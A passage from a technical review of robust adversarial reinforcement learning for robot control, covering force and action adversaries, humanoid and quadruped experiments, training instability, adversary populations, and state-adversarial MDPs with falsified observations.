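It follows that if an agent earns at least a return R under every force the adversary may apply, it also earns at least R under every change in physics that those forces can imitate. To imitate a change, the forces must act in the right places and be strong enough. On Hopper and Walker2D, the adversary pushed only the feet, while the test changed the mass of the torso. A push on a foot can't exactly imitate a heavier torso, so the argument doesn't cover this test, and the good experimental result still needs an explanation.

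The argument also holds only if the agent can withstand all the allowed forces, not just those the adversary found. An agent that has learned to recover from well-timed pushes may still fail under a small, steady load. Pinto and colleagues therefore present the link between resisting forces and coping with changed conditions as a hypothesis.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tested this hypothesis again on two simulated balancing tasks, with 20 seeds per method. They used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose the action with the highest estimate. They measured cost, so lower numbers are better. On a single pendulum, RARL was no better than plain DDPG. Under the strongest constant force, the costs were 28.5 and 28.8. With the most difficult combination of masses, they were 21.9 for RARL and 19.4 for DDPG.

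Lee and Lee also trained agents under random forces on a double pendulum, in which a second pole stands on top of the first. These agents had lower costs than RARL's in eight of the nine combinations of masses. Training against forces therefore did prepare agents for changed masses, but the forces didn't have to come from a learned adversary.

Lee and Lee's own method, CoDRA, brings back the H-infinity idea of harm per unit of disturbance. Its adversary maximises the ratio

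total cost / total squared force

Making every push 10% stronger raises the squared force by 21%, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost rises by more than 21%. Training against this adversary clearly helped the double pendulum agent withstand forces. At a constant force of 2, its cost was 0.62, compared with 2.54 after training under random forces. The average costs over the changed masses were 0.89 and 1.28, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Both tasks are much simpler than walking, so they don't overturn the results on Hopper or Walker2D. CoDRA also lacks the formal guarantee of H-infinity control, because its ratio uses the disturbances the adversary has learned rather than the worst possible ones.

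### Attacks through the agent's own motors

The adversary can also interfere with the agent's actions. Pinto and colleagues compared this to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car, and preferred to let the adversary do things the agent can't. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, chose to interfere with actions because it is simple. The experimenter doesn't have to choose where to push or write down an uncertainty set. A single number α between 0 and 1 determines the adversary's influence.

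In their *probabilistic* version, the adversary sometimes takes over completely. If the agent chooses action a and the adversary chooses b, then

executed action = a with probability 1 − α, or b with probability α

In the *noisy* version, the adversary always has partial control:

executed action = (1 − α)a + αb

Suppose α = 0.1, the agent chooses a torque of 0.5, and the adversary chooses −1. In the probabilistic version, the motor delivers 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the noisy version, it delivers 0.35 at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to sudden shoves and the noisy version to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight.

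The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, and its Bellman equation is unusually simple:

V(s) = (1 − α) × max over a of Q(s, a) + α × min over b of Q(s, b)

The maximum and the minimum are separate, so the agent can always take the action with the highest Q and never needs to act at random. The adversary still influences that choice through the values of later states. Near a cliff, a single replaced action could send the agent over the edge, so states there have low values and the agent keeps its distance. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, a 2023 paper on the theory of this model, notes that the model is closely related to total-variation uncertainty sets.

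In the noisy version, acting at random can help the agent. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict the sign of the agent's action, so its best choice is 0 and the reward rises to 0.81.

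Tessler and colleagues proved that a training procedure converges to the max-min value for the probabilistic version in a small environment. The procedure repeatedly finds the agent's best reply to the current adversary and then adjusts the adversary. The guarantee no longer holds with neural networks.

They built both versions on DDPG and tuned the settings on Hopper, training five seeds per setting. They evaluated each final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, using body masses that the agent had not met in training. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings had large and unpredictable effects. With the settings chosen on Hopper, both versions beat plain DDPG in most of the other MuJoCo tasks, with and without perturbations.

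The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. Lee and Lee later found a similar problem on their version of the task. With α = 0.1 and no disturbance, the probabilistic and noisy versions had costs of 4.2 and 8.2, compared with 0.6 for plain DDPG. But when the double pendulum had a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, the probabilistic version had by far the lowest cost, 1.65, compared with 6.75 for RARL.

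In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues tested where the improvement comes from by keeping the robust training objective but collecting data without the adversary's interference. The noisy version kept nearly all of its advantage, so the changed objective seems to matter more for that version than collecting data under attack. The probabilistic version needed both the changed objective and the adversary's interference during data collection.

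### Evidence from physical robots

The clearest comparison on hardware, rather than in simulation, comes from *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. The adversary altered the robot's observations, actions, motor torques and joint controller settings. It also chose at each time step whether to attack and received a penalty for each attack, so it learned to concentrate on vulnerable moments such as the first step onto a staircase.

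The researchers trained the robot's policy in simulation, then ran the robot 20 times on each of five terrains. The baseline was a policy trained with domain randomisation over the same kinds of perturbation.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

On the stairs, the robot succeeded 17 times instead of 9, which is unlikely to be chance. On grass it succeeded 19 times instead of 16, which may well be chance, but all five differences are in the same direction. In a separate test with a 48-second dance, the robot lost its balance after 26 seconds under the baseline policy but finished under the adversarially trained one. These results are good evidence that a learned adversary can help a real robot. They are weaker evidence for RARL in particular,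 because the adversary falsified observations and applied no outside forces.

Two other humanoid projects did train with outside forces. *HAFO* (2025) combines adversarial training of the robot's upper body with forces that follow a training schedule. In simulated tests with pushes from eight directions, its controller withstood stronger forces in most directions than either a version trained without the forces or a baseline controller. *HAFO* concludes that the adversarial training and the force schedule both help. The controller also completed several tasks involving external forces on a physical G1.

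A robot can also be prepared for pushes without a learned adversary. The controller in *ADAPT* (2026) estimates the disturbance acting on the robot's joints and passes the estimate to the policy, which was trained under forces of up to 40 newtons. In the hardware tests, an operator pushed the robot's torso and shoulder, and the researchers hung weights of up to 4 kg from one hand, a heavier load than the policy was trained with. They credit the estimate with improving the robot's balance during contact.

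All these policies learned in simulation, where a fall does no damage. In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) trained a four-legged robot against an adversary in the real world. The adversary sent imaginary horizontal forces to the robot's controller, which moved the body as if something had pushed it. These forces could reach about 150 newtons, nearly the robot's weight. Starting with full-strength attacks would have been dangerous, and an excessive disturbance during debugging tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

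Kobayashi's method adjusts the adversary's strength automatically. The robot plans its movements with a learned model that predicts what will happen next, and the adversary applies forces to make those predictions fail. When the forces worsen the predictions by more than a set tolerance, the method weakens the adversary. The forces stayed close to a harmless background level in the first half of training and grew once the model had become accurate.

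The robot needed about 80 minutes of recorded experience, although the whole experiment took more than six hours. After 40 minutes, it tried to stay in place against large forces and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it walked in the direction of the push, and its return under large forces had risen from 682 to 703. When a person pulled the robot in four directions, it stepped along with each pull and stayed upright. Kobayashi did not train a comparison robot without an adversary, so the evidence that the adversary helped is that the robot's behaviour changed after the forces grew. Another 40 minutes of training made the disturbances more aggressive, and the robot began to lose its balance more often.

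## Why does training against a disturbance agent become unstable or overcautious?

Kobayashi's four-legged robot began to lose its balance more often when it trained longer against an adversary. Such training can fail because the two learners keep adapting to each other without converging, or because the adversary becomes so strong that the agent learns only to be overcautious or learns nothing at all.

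### Two players that circle each other

A game with one number per player shows how the chase begins. Suppose a robot leans by an amount x, a sideways wind blows with strength y, and the return is

L(x, y) = xy

Positive x means leaning north and positive y means wind from the north, so the robot gains by leaning into the wind. The robot changes x to raise the return, and the adversary changes y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither player can do better by changing its own number.

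The gradient is y for the robot and x for the adversary. If both take a step of size 0.1 at the same moment, then

new x = x + 0.1y

new y = y − 0.1x

Squaring and adding these gives 1.01(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, an increase of about 0.5%. The robot leans into the wind, the wind reverses, and the robot leans the other way. One full cycle takes about 63 steps and leaves the players 37% further from the equilibrium. With smaller steps, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

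If the players take turns, as in RARL, the spiral becomes a closed loop and they never reach the equilibrium. A method called *extra-gradient* does reach it. Each player takes a trial step, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move from the original point. In this game, this shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.5% per step. Real training involves thousands of parameters and other effects that can damp the circling, so the example shows only that gradient steps can fail.

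### Instability in a simple control problem

The same trouble also occurs in problems that engineers can solve exactly. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and the disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. They found that alternating training could make the system unstable even when both players had exact gradients.

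In one example, the state s is a single number that changes according to

next s = 2.7s − 0.45u − 0.15w

The agent chooses u = −Ks and the adversary chooses w = −Ls, so each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The agent's loss at each step is s² + u² − 2.07w², where the last term penalizes the adversary for using force, similar to the penalty in Morimoto and Doya's game.

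With K = −4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the state shrinks quickly. But an adversary trained against this agent keeps raising L. Once L passes about 2.5, the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit.

An agent with K = −6.6 can withstand the adversary, whose best reply is L = −2.56. But if the adversary is held fixed at this reply while the agent trains, the agent learns to destabilise the system. The fixed adversary pushes in proportion to the state s and incurs a penalty of 13.6s² at every step, which is subtracted from the agent's own penalty. If the agent steers less, its own penalty falls below 13.6s², and a larger state then lowers the total.

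Zhang and colleagues found a condition that tells these two starting policies apart. For this system, it is

0.15√(1 + K²) / [ 1.44(1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|) ] < 1

The left side is the H-infinity norm, the largest possible ratio of error to disturbance after weighting both by their costs. It equals 1.33 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. Training can fail even when the initial policy meets the condition, as the second example shows, so the order of updates matters too. Training provably converges if the agent starts from a policy that meets the condition and takes small steps, and the adversary finds its best response after each step. The agent then meets the condition throughout training.

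If the starting policy fails the condition, gradient steps can first reduce the norm. After these steps, the agent that started at K = −4.6 reached the equilibrium even with simple alternating updates. RARL's original adversary has a limit on its force instead of a penalty for using it, and walking robots are not linear, so neither the failures nor the guarantee applies directly to those settings.

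### When the adversary is too strong or too weak

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning to be a powerful adversary is easier than learning to control the system. The adversary can then improve so much faster than the agent that the agent rarely succeeds.

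*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a simulated driving task, where the agent has to merge onto a highway and the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 rounds of training, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the agent could enter it. Every policy then left the agent at the end of the ramp with the lowest possible reward, so it had no better outcome to learn from and never recovered.

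A weak adversary causes the opposite problem. If the other car always keeps its distance, the agent never discovers that a collision is possible. The right strength may also vary within a task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a large disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing nearly impossible. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route. Otherwise, the adversary must be weaker on the bridge or the agent will never get across.

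### Several adversaries instead of one

An agent that trains against one adversary may learn to handle only that adversary's behavior. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east in a wind from the north or south. If the adversary always chooses a north wind, the robot learns to lean north, and it may become unstable when the wind stops.

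The RAP method starts with several randomly initialised adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. The agent learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it plays in. In the game L = xy, an even mixture of y = 1 and y = −1 gives an average return of zero for every x, so the agent no longer gains by making x positive or negative.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues tested agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others. Agents trained against three adversaries did well against nearly all of them. On Hopper, performance under changed friction improved as the number of adversaries rose to three, then tended to decline as more were added. Total experience was fixed, so each adversary in a larger group got less practice, but the experiments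 don't establish that this caused the decline.

RAP gives easy adversaries as much weight as hard ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes ROLAH, which trains the agent on its average return against only the k hardest adversaries in the group. If an agent earns 900, 800, 300 and 200 against four adversaries, RAP tries to raise the average of all four, 550, while ROLAH with k = 2 tries to raise the average of the lowest two, 250. Averaging over a few adversaries also prevents a single unrealistic one, such as one that gives a helicopter physically impossible properties, from dominating.

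Dong and colleagues tested each finished agent by training new adversaries against it. The table gives normalised returns, where higher is better.

| Return under a newly trained adversary | No adversary in training | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2D | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

With no disturbance, ROLAH had the highest return on Hopper and HalfCheetah and roughly matched ordinary training on Walker2D. The standard deviations of its results under attack ranged from 0.14 to 0.23, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. RAP's agents scored only 0.43 on Walker2D even without a disturbance, which suggests RAP trained poorly on that task for reasons unrelated to attacks.

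A larger group of adversaries is more likely to include one that is nearly as damaging as the strongest. If a randomly drawn adversary had a 5% chance of being that damaging, 59 draws would include at least one with 95% probability. For neural networks, nobody knows this chance and it may be tiny, so ROLAH trains its adversaries instead of only drawing them at random.

### Letting the agent anticipate the adversary

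In the max-min objective, the agent first commits to a policy and the adversary then responds. Economists call this a leader-follower or *Stackelberg* game. Huang and colleagues use a gradient for the agent that accounts for how the adversary's best response will change when the agent changes its policy.

The wind game shows the benefit if the adversary receives a small penalty for using force, so that the return becomes xy + ½y². The adversary's best reply is then y = −x. An agent that anticipates this reply maximizes −½x², so each gradient step of size 0.1 brings x 10% closer to zero, and the spiral disappears. For a neural network, however, calculating the adversary's reaction requires second derivatives, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

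The method also changes the adversary's goal so that the task remains solvable. A third learner, the *oracle*, trains in whatever environment the adversary has created, and its return estimates the best that any agent could achieve there. The adversary maximises

−c × agent's return + (1 − c) × oracle's return

With c = 1, this is the usual max-min adversary. With c = 0.5, the adversary maximizes *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have earned. Suppose blocking the lane leaves both the agent and the oracle with 0, while cutting in late leaves the agent with 2 and the oracle with 10. The max-min adversary blocks the lane, while the regret adversary cuts in late because that produces a gap of 8 and blocking produces none.

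In the highway task, the agent trained with c = 0.5 learned to enter the middle lane and move immediately to the far lane, away from the other car. It earned much more reward than the other agents across different levels of aggressiveness. The second task was landing a simulated spacecraft whose engines respond late. Agents trained with c = 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, while those trained with 0.6 or 1 were overcautious and those trained with 0 were fragile. With c fixed at 0.5, the new gradient also made training steadier than ordinary updates did. These results come from five seeds per method on two fairly small tasks. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) uses a leader-follower method for the same purpose when several agents learn at once, after ordinary adversarial updates proved quite unstable.

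### Adding noise to the updates

Gradient methods can also stop in the wrong place. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give an example in which the return is

x²y² − xy

The agent again chooses x to raise the return, and the adversary chooses y to lower it. The equilibrium is at zero, but both gradients also vanish wherever xy = 0.5. At x = 1 and y = 0.5, for instance, the return is −0.25, the lowest that any x gives against this y. The agent could raise its return by changing x in either direction, but its gradient is zero, so a gradient step leaves x unchanged. If the players start with xy above 0.5, both ordinary gradient steps and extra-gradient get stuck in this way, at least when the steps are very small.

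Langevin sampling adds random noise to every update:

new parameters = old parameters + step × gradient + noise

The noise moves the players off the flat spot, and the gradients can then move them farther from it. Over time, the method samples from a range of policies instead of looking for a single best one, much as RAP samples from a range of adversaries.

Kamalaruban and colleagues trained agents on eight MuJoCo tasks with the noisy version of action interference, then changed the robots' mass and friction. Their agents did better overall than those trained with ordinary or extra-gradient updates, including on InvertedPendulum, where Tessler and colleagues had difficulty. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tried 24 noise settings per task for it and only six for each alternative. They also found that agents trained with Langevin noise and no adversary were about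 as robust as agents trained adversarially with ordinary updates, or more so, which suggests that part of the benefit may come from the noise itself.

### Adjusting the adversary's strength

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the adversary at every state, whereas the oracle evaluates a whole environment. The method permits an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still keep a set fraction of the return that the strongest attack would destroy. If the agent could earn 100 from a state without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, a fraction of 0.6 means the adapted policy must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. This allows strong attacks on open ground but only weak ones on the bridge.

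The fraction also determines how cautious the agent becomes. At 0.6, a safer route is worth taking if it improves the worst case by more than about 1.5 points for every point of nominal return it loses. In practice, a network estimates the return for 40 attack strengths and finds the largest acceptable one. Training then draws a strength at random, usually below that limit, so that the network keeps learning about the whole range.

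In the experiments, fractions between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The resulting agent had a higher return than agents trained at random strengths, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. But the tests covered only false observations on HalfCheetah, with three seeds, so the method's value against physical disturbances is still unknown.

The cost-to-disturbance ratio of Lee and Lee limits the adversary without an oracle or a chosen fraction. In their method, CoDRA, the adversary maximises the logarithm of the ratio and the agent minimises it. The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference:

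log(total cost) − log(total squared force)

The agent can't change the second term directly, so its updates point in the same direction as in RARL, and only the adversary's incentive changes. On the double pendulum, CoDRA's agents fell in 8% of episodes under a constant force of 4, while agents trained by RARL, domain randomisation and three other methods fell in 54% to 100%. CoDRA's agents did much worse beyond the training limit of 5, falling in 78% of episodes under a force of 6.

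### Adversaries or random physics?

Domain randomisation avoids all these difficulties because it has no second learner, and the experimenter simply chooses ranges of physical properties. Vinitsky and colleagues compared it with adversaries that interfered with the robot's actions. They tested the agents with many combinations of mass and friction, and then with high friction on some body parts and low friction on others. The table gives average returns over ten seeds.

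| Test | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, uneven friction | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, uneven friction | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
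| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, uneven friction | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Domain randomisation performed best on Hopper and on Ant, a four-legged robot. It had an advantage in the mass and friction tests because it trained on the same ranges. The single adversary did slightly worse than ordinary training on two of those three tests, unlike in the RARL experiments. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto and colleagues chose carefully where the adversary could push.

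On HalfCheetah, agents trained with domain randomisation did much worse than those trained normally, even on the ranges used in training. Friction varied from 0.1 to 0.9 times the standard value, and the agent learned to run well on slippery floors at the expense of its performance on all others. When the range was 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation produced the most robust agent. An average return can hide poor performance in some conditions. EPOpt, an earlier method, reduces this problem by sampling physical parameters at random but training only on the episodes with the lowest returns.

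The results also depend on the type of test. On Lee and Lee's single pendulum, domain randomisation, which trains the agent with different masses, had the lowest cost with the most difficult combination of masses, 11.8 compared with 16.7 for CoDRA. But this training made the agent worse at resisting a push. Under a constant force of 6, domain randomisation had the highest cost of the main methods, 53.6, compared with 34.1 for CoDRA and 28.8 for ordinary training. On the double pendulum, CoDRA beat domain randomisation at every force and in eight of the nine combinations of masses, losing only when the lower pole was light and the upper one heavy.

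These results favour randomising the physical quantities that engineers know to be uncertain, provided they can choose sensible ranges. A learned adversary is more useful for disturbances that are hard to list in advance, such as pushes that arrive at the worst moment. With both methods, somebody must limit how severe the disturbances can be. An approach based on the oracle could check those limits by training a separate agent on each extreme condition alone. If even that agent fails, the condition may be too severe to include.

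## What can an agent achieve when its observations are falsified?

An agent loses nothing to false observations if its policy chooses good actions whatever it observes. Whether such a policy exists depends on how far the observations can differ from the true state, and on whether the right action changes within that distance.

### The state-adversarial MDP

The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may report when the true state is s. At each step, the adversary sees s and reports some ŝ from B(s). The agent sees only ŝ and chooses its action from its policy π(ŝ), but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s.

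For the walking robot with a perturbation budget of 0.05, B(s) contains every list of 17 numbers in which each number is within 0.05 of its true value. If B(s) contained every possible state, the reports might carry no information, and in the worst case the agent could do no better than ignore them.

### Finding the strongest attack

As in robust planning, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP once the agent's policy is fixed. Here its actions are the reports in B(s). After the report ŝ, the next state is s′ with probability

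sum over a of π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a)

An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A strongest attack therefore exists, it is the most damaging one from every state at once, and it doesn't need randomness. The agent's value under this attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of [ sum over a of π(a | ŝ) × ( r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ) ]

This resembles the robust Bellman equation, except that the adversary minimises over reports instead of transition probabilities. Repeated updates converge for the same reason.

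In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such an adversary with PPO. This requires running the agent and recording its rewards, but not access to its network. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, an ordinary PPO agent earned a reward of 7,117 without an attack and 5,486 under random noise. The strongest earlier attack reduced the reward to 489, and the learned adversary reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

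### Two states and no best policy

Choosing the agent's policy is harder. Suppose an episode has one step and starts in state A or state B. The agent earns 1 point for going left in A or right in B, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may report either state.

| Policy | Worst case in A | Worst case in B |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the report | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always go left | 1 | 0 |
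| Always go right | 0 | 1 |

Acting on the report is the best policy without an adversary, but it is the worst in this table because the adversary always reports the wrong state. The coin toss is safe because it doesn't depend on the report. Every deterministic policy earns 0 in at least one state, so only a random policy can guarantee more than 0 in both.

No policy is best in both states. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left after the report "A", and q the probability that it goes left after "B". In state A, the adversary chooses the report that makes going left less likely, so the agent's worst case is the smaller of p and q. In state B, the worst case is 1 minus the larger of p and q. These two values add up to at most 1, but a policy that was best in both states would need to earn 1 in each.

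An ordinary MDP always has a policy that depends only on the current state and is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no such policy, even if stochastic policies are allowed. They also proved that a stochastic policy can guarantee returns that no deterministic policy matches in every state.

A designer who knows how often episodes start in each state can still use those frequencies to choose a policy. If episodes start in A 70% of the time, always going left guarantees an average of 0.7, while the coin toss guarantees 0.5. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that for any fixed starting probabilities, some policy has the highest possible worst-case return if the agent is allowed to use randomness and memory.

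### What memory can and cannot do

Memory can help because the agent may know something about the true state that isn't in the current report. Suppose the state always starts at A and then alternates between A and B. If the agent uses only the current report, the adversary can limit the agent to one point every two steps by always reporting A. An agent that counts its steps can ignore the reports, alternate between left and right, and earn a point at every step.

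Falsified observations are hard to handle because they hide the true state from the agent. When the adversary falsifying them is held fixed, the agent in training faces a partially observable MDP, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021. Each observation is then only evidence about the true state, and the best policy may depend on every earlier observation and action. With a fixed disturbance agent, the agent in training still observes the true state, so it faces an ordinary MDP.

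One demonstration used a small grid with a goal and several traps, in which the adversary could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's location. The researchers calculated the agent's policy exactly, using a table instead of a neural network, so there were no approximation errors. The adversary still led the agent into a trap repeatedly. A planner for partially observable problems then found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the effect of the attack. However, this policy was designed against one fixed adversary, not one that adapts.

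Memory helps little if an agent has never trained under attack. On Walker2D, under the strongest attack found, ordinary PPO agents earned 1,086 without memory and 1,259 with it. On HalfCheetah, the agent with memory did worse, earning −886 compared with −660 without it.

Memory also doesn't guarantee that one policy is best in every state. Suppose the state in the two-state example never changes during a long episode. The adversary can report A at every step in both states, so the agent's history gives it no way to tell them apart. Each time it goes left, it gains a point if the state is A and misses one if the state is B. (In this model, the agent doesn't observe its rewards during the episode. If it did, the first payment would reveal the state.)

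Kaplowitz and colleagues used a similar argument to show that some problems have no policy that is best in every state, a question the 2020 paper had left open. In that paper's three-state example, one policy guarantees 0, 100 and 100 in the three states, while acting at random guarantees 50 in each. A policy that was best in every state would have to guarantee at least 50 in the first state and 100 in the other two. To earn anything in the first state, it must sometimes change its action after a run of truthful reports. The adversary can imitate that run in the third state, where changing the action reduces the reward, so the policy cannot guarantee 100 there.

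They also calculated near-optimal policies for short games, including a version of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, limited to 12 decisions. With the game's usual start, the agent could follow a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen, so false observations did no harm. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore made the game start in one of two similar-looking situations with equal probability. The best average return was 0.857 without an adversary. With an adversary, it was 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did, so memory recovered more than half of the loss.

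Memory can also help the adversary more than the agent. In one small constructed game, the agent can guarantee a value of 0.25 if neither side has memory, but only 0 if both do, because the adversary can then adapt its reports to the agent's first action.

Exact calculations become too slow because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In randomly generated games, the method took about 1.5 seconds for six decisions, 52 seconds for eight and 2,200 seconds for ten. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same asymmetry between attack and defence. An optimal attack can be computed in polynomial time, while computing an optimal defence is NP-hard in general. If the adversary can't falsify observations, the defence can also be computed in polynomial time.

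### How much return can false observations cost?

A policy that reacts only slightly to false observations can lose only a limited amount. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Let D be the largest such distance between the action probabilities π(s) and π(ŝ), over all states s and allowed reports ŝ. D is 0 for a policy that ignores its observations and, in the two-state example, 1 for a policy that always acts on the report.

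Let R be the largest size of any reward. At each step, the false report changes the action with probability at most D. A changed action costs at most 2R/(1 − γ), which is the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns. Adding up the discounted steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so

nominal value − value under the strongest attack ≤ 2R × D / (1 − γ)²

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this form. Their constant, 2R × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²), is slightly smaller because their proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, their constant is 19,802 and the corrected one is 20,000, so the correction makes little practical difference.

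The bound is very loose. With these numbers, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 points. The bound is informative only if it is below 200, which requires D to be below 0.01. In general, D must be below 1 − γ.

Continuous actions make this requirement especially strict. PPO usually draws each torque from a normal distribution. If a false observation shifts the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, D is already 0.04 for a single torque. A large D doesn't prove that a policy is fragile, because D is 1 for a deterministic policy even if the torque changes only from 0.500 to 0.501, which would hardly affect the robot.

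A small D doesn't prove that a policy is good either, because the bound only limits how much return an attack can remove. An attack can't lower the return of a robot that never moves, however poor that return is. The bound has mainly been used to justify penalising policies during training when their actions change too much within the perturbation budget.

### If the right action never changes

The two-state example depends on a falsified observation that hides which action is right. In Pong, by contrast, a tiny change to the pixels leaves the ball plainly in the same place, so the paddle should make the same move. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases its reply to the negative results on this difference.

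Let Q\* be the Q function of the best ordinary policy. Their *consistency assumption* is that for every state s and every allowed report ŝ, the same action has the highest Q\*:

best action according to Q\*(ŝ, ·) = best action according to Q\*(s, ·)

Under this assumption, the best ordinary policy takes the right action whatever the adversary reports, so it earns the same return under attack as it does without one. No policy can earn more, with or without an adversary, so this policy is also the best robust policy in every state. It needs neither randomness nor memory.

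In a follow-up paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build the condition into the problem's definition. In this *intrinsic* SA-MDP (ISA-MDP), the adversary may use only reports that leave the best action unchanged. They argue that this rules out very few of the reports possible in a realistic SA-MDP.

This result seems at odds with how easy ordinarily trained agents are to attack, since ordinary training already aims for the best ordinary policy. The explanation in both papers is that training makes the estimate of Q\* accurate on average, while robustness requires a small error everywhere. Suppose the states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and a network picks the wrong action only in 20 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide. It is wrong in 0.2% of states, so it performs almost perfectly without an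 adversary. But every state is within about 0.025 of one of these intervals, so an adversary that can shift the reported state by that distance can always make the network err.

An agent may be vulnerable because its network is inaccurate, as in this example, or because the best action is itself uncertain, as in the grid with traps. A sufficiently accurate network is enough to protect the agent if the consistency assumption holds, but otherwise even a perfect estimate of Q\* leaves it open to attack.

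### How plausible is the condition?

Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare. In a state space with d dimensions, they estimate the volume of exceptional states at around ε^d, which is tiny for a robot that observes 17 numbers. The proof of this figure in the 2024 paper assumes that Q\* is continuous and that only finitely many states have a tie for the best action.

That requirement is much stricter than it sounds. In two or more dimensions, a finite number of points can't separate the region where left is best from the region where right is best. The two regions are usually divided by a surface of states where both actions are equally good. If a connected region had only finitely many ties, the same action would be best almost everywhere in it.

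States within ε of the surface are exceptional, and their volume is proportional to ε instead of ε^d. Suppose a state consists of 17 numbers between 0 and 1, and the best action changes when the first number passes 0.5. With ε = 0.05, a tenth of all states are exceptional, whereas the volume around a single tied state would be 10⁻¹⁷. An agent whose best action changes during a task will also tend to pass through these states.

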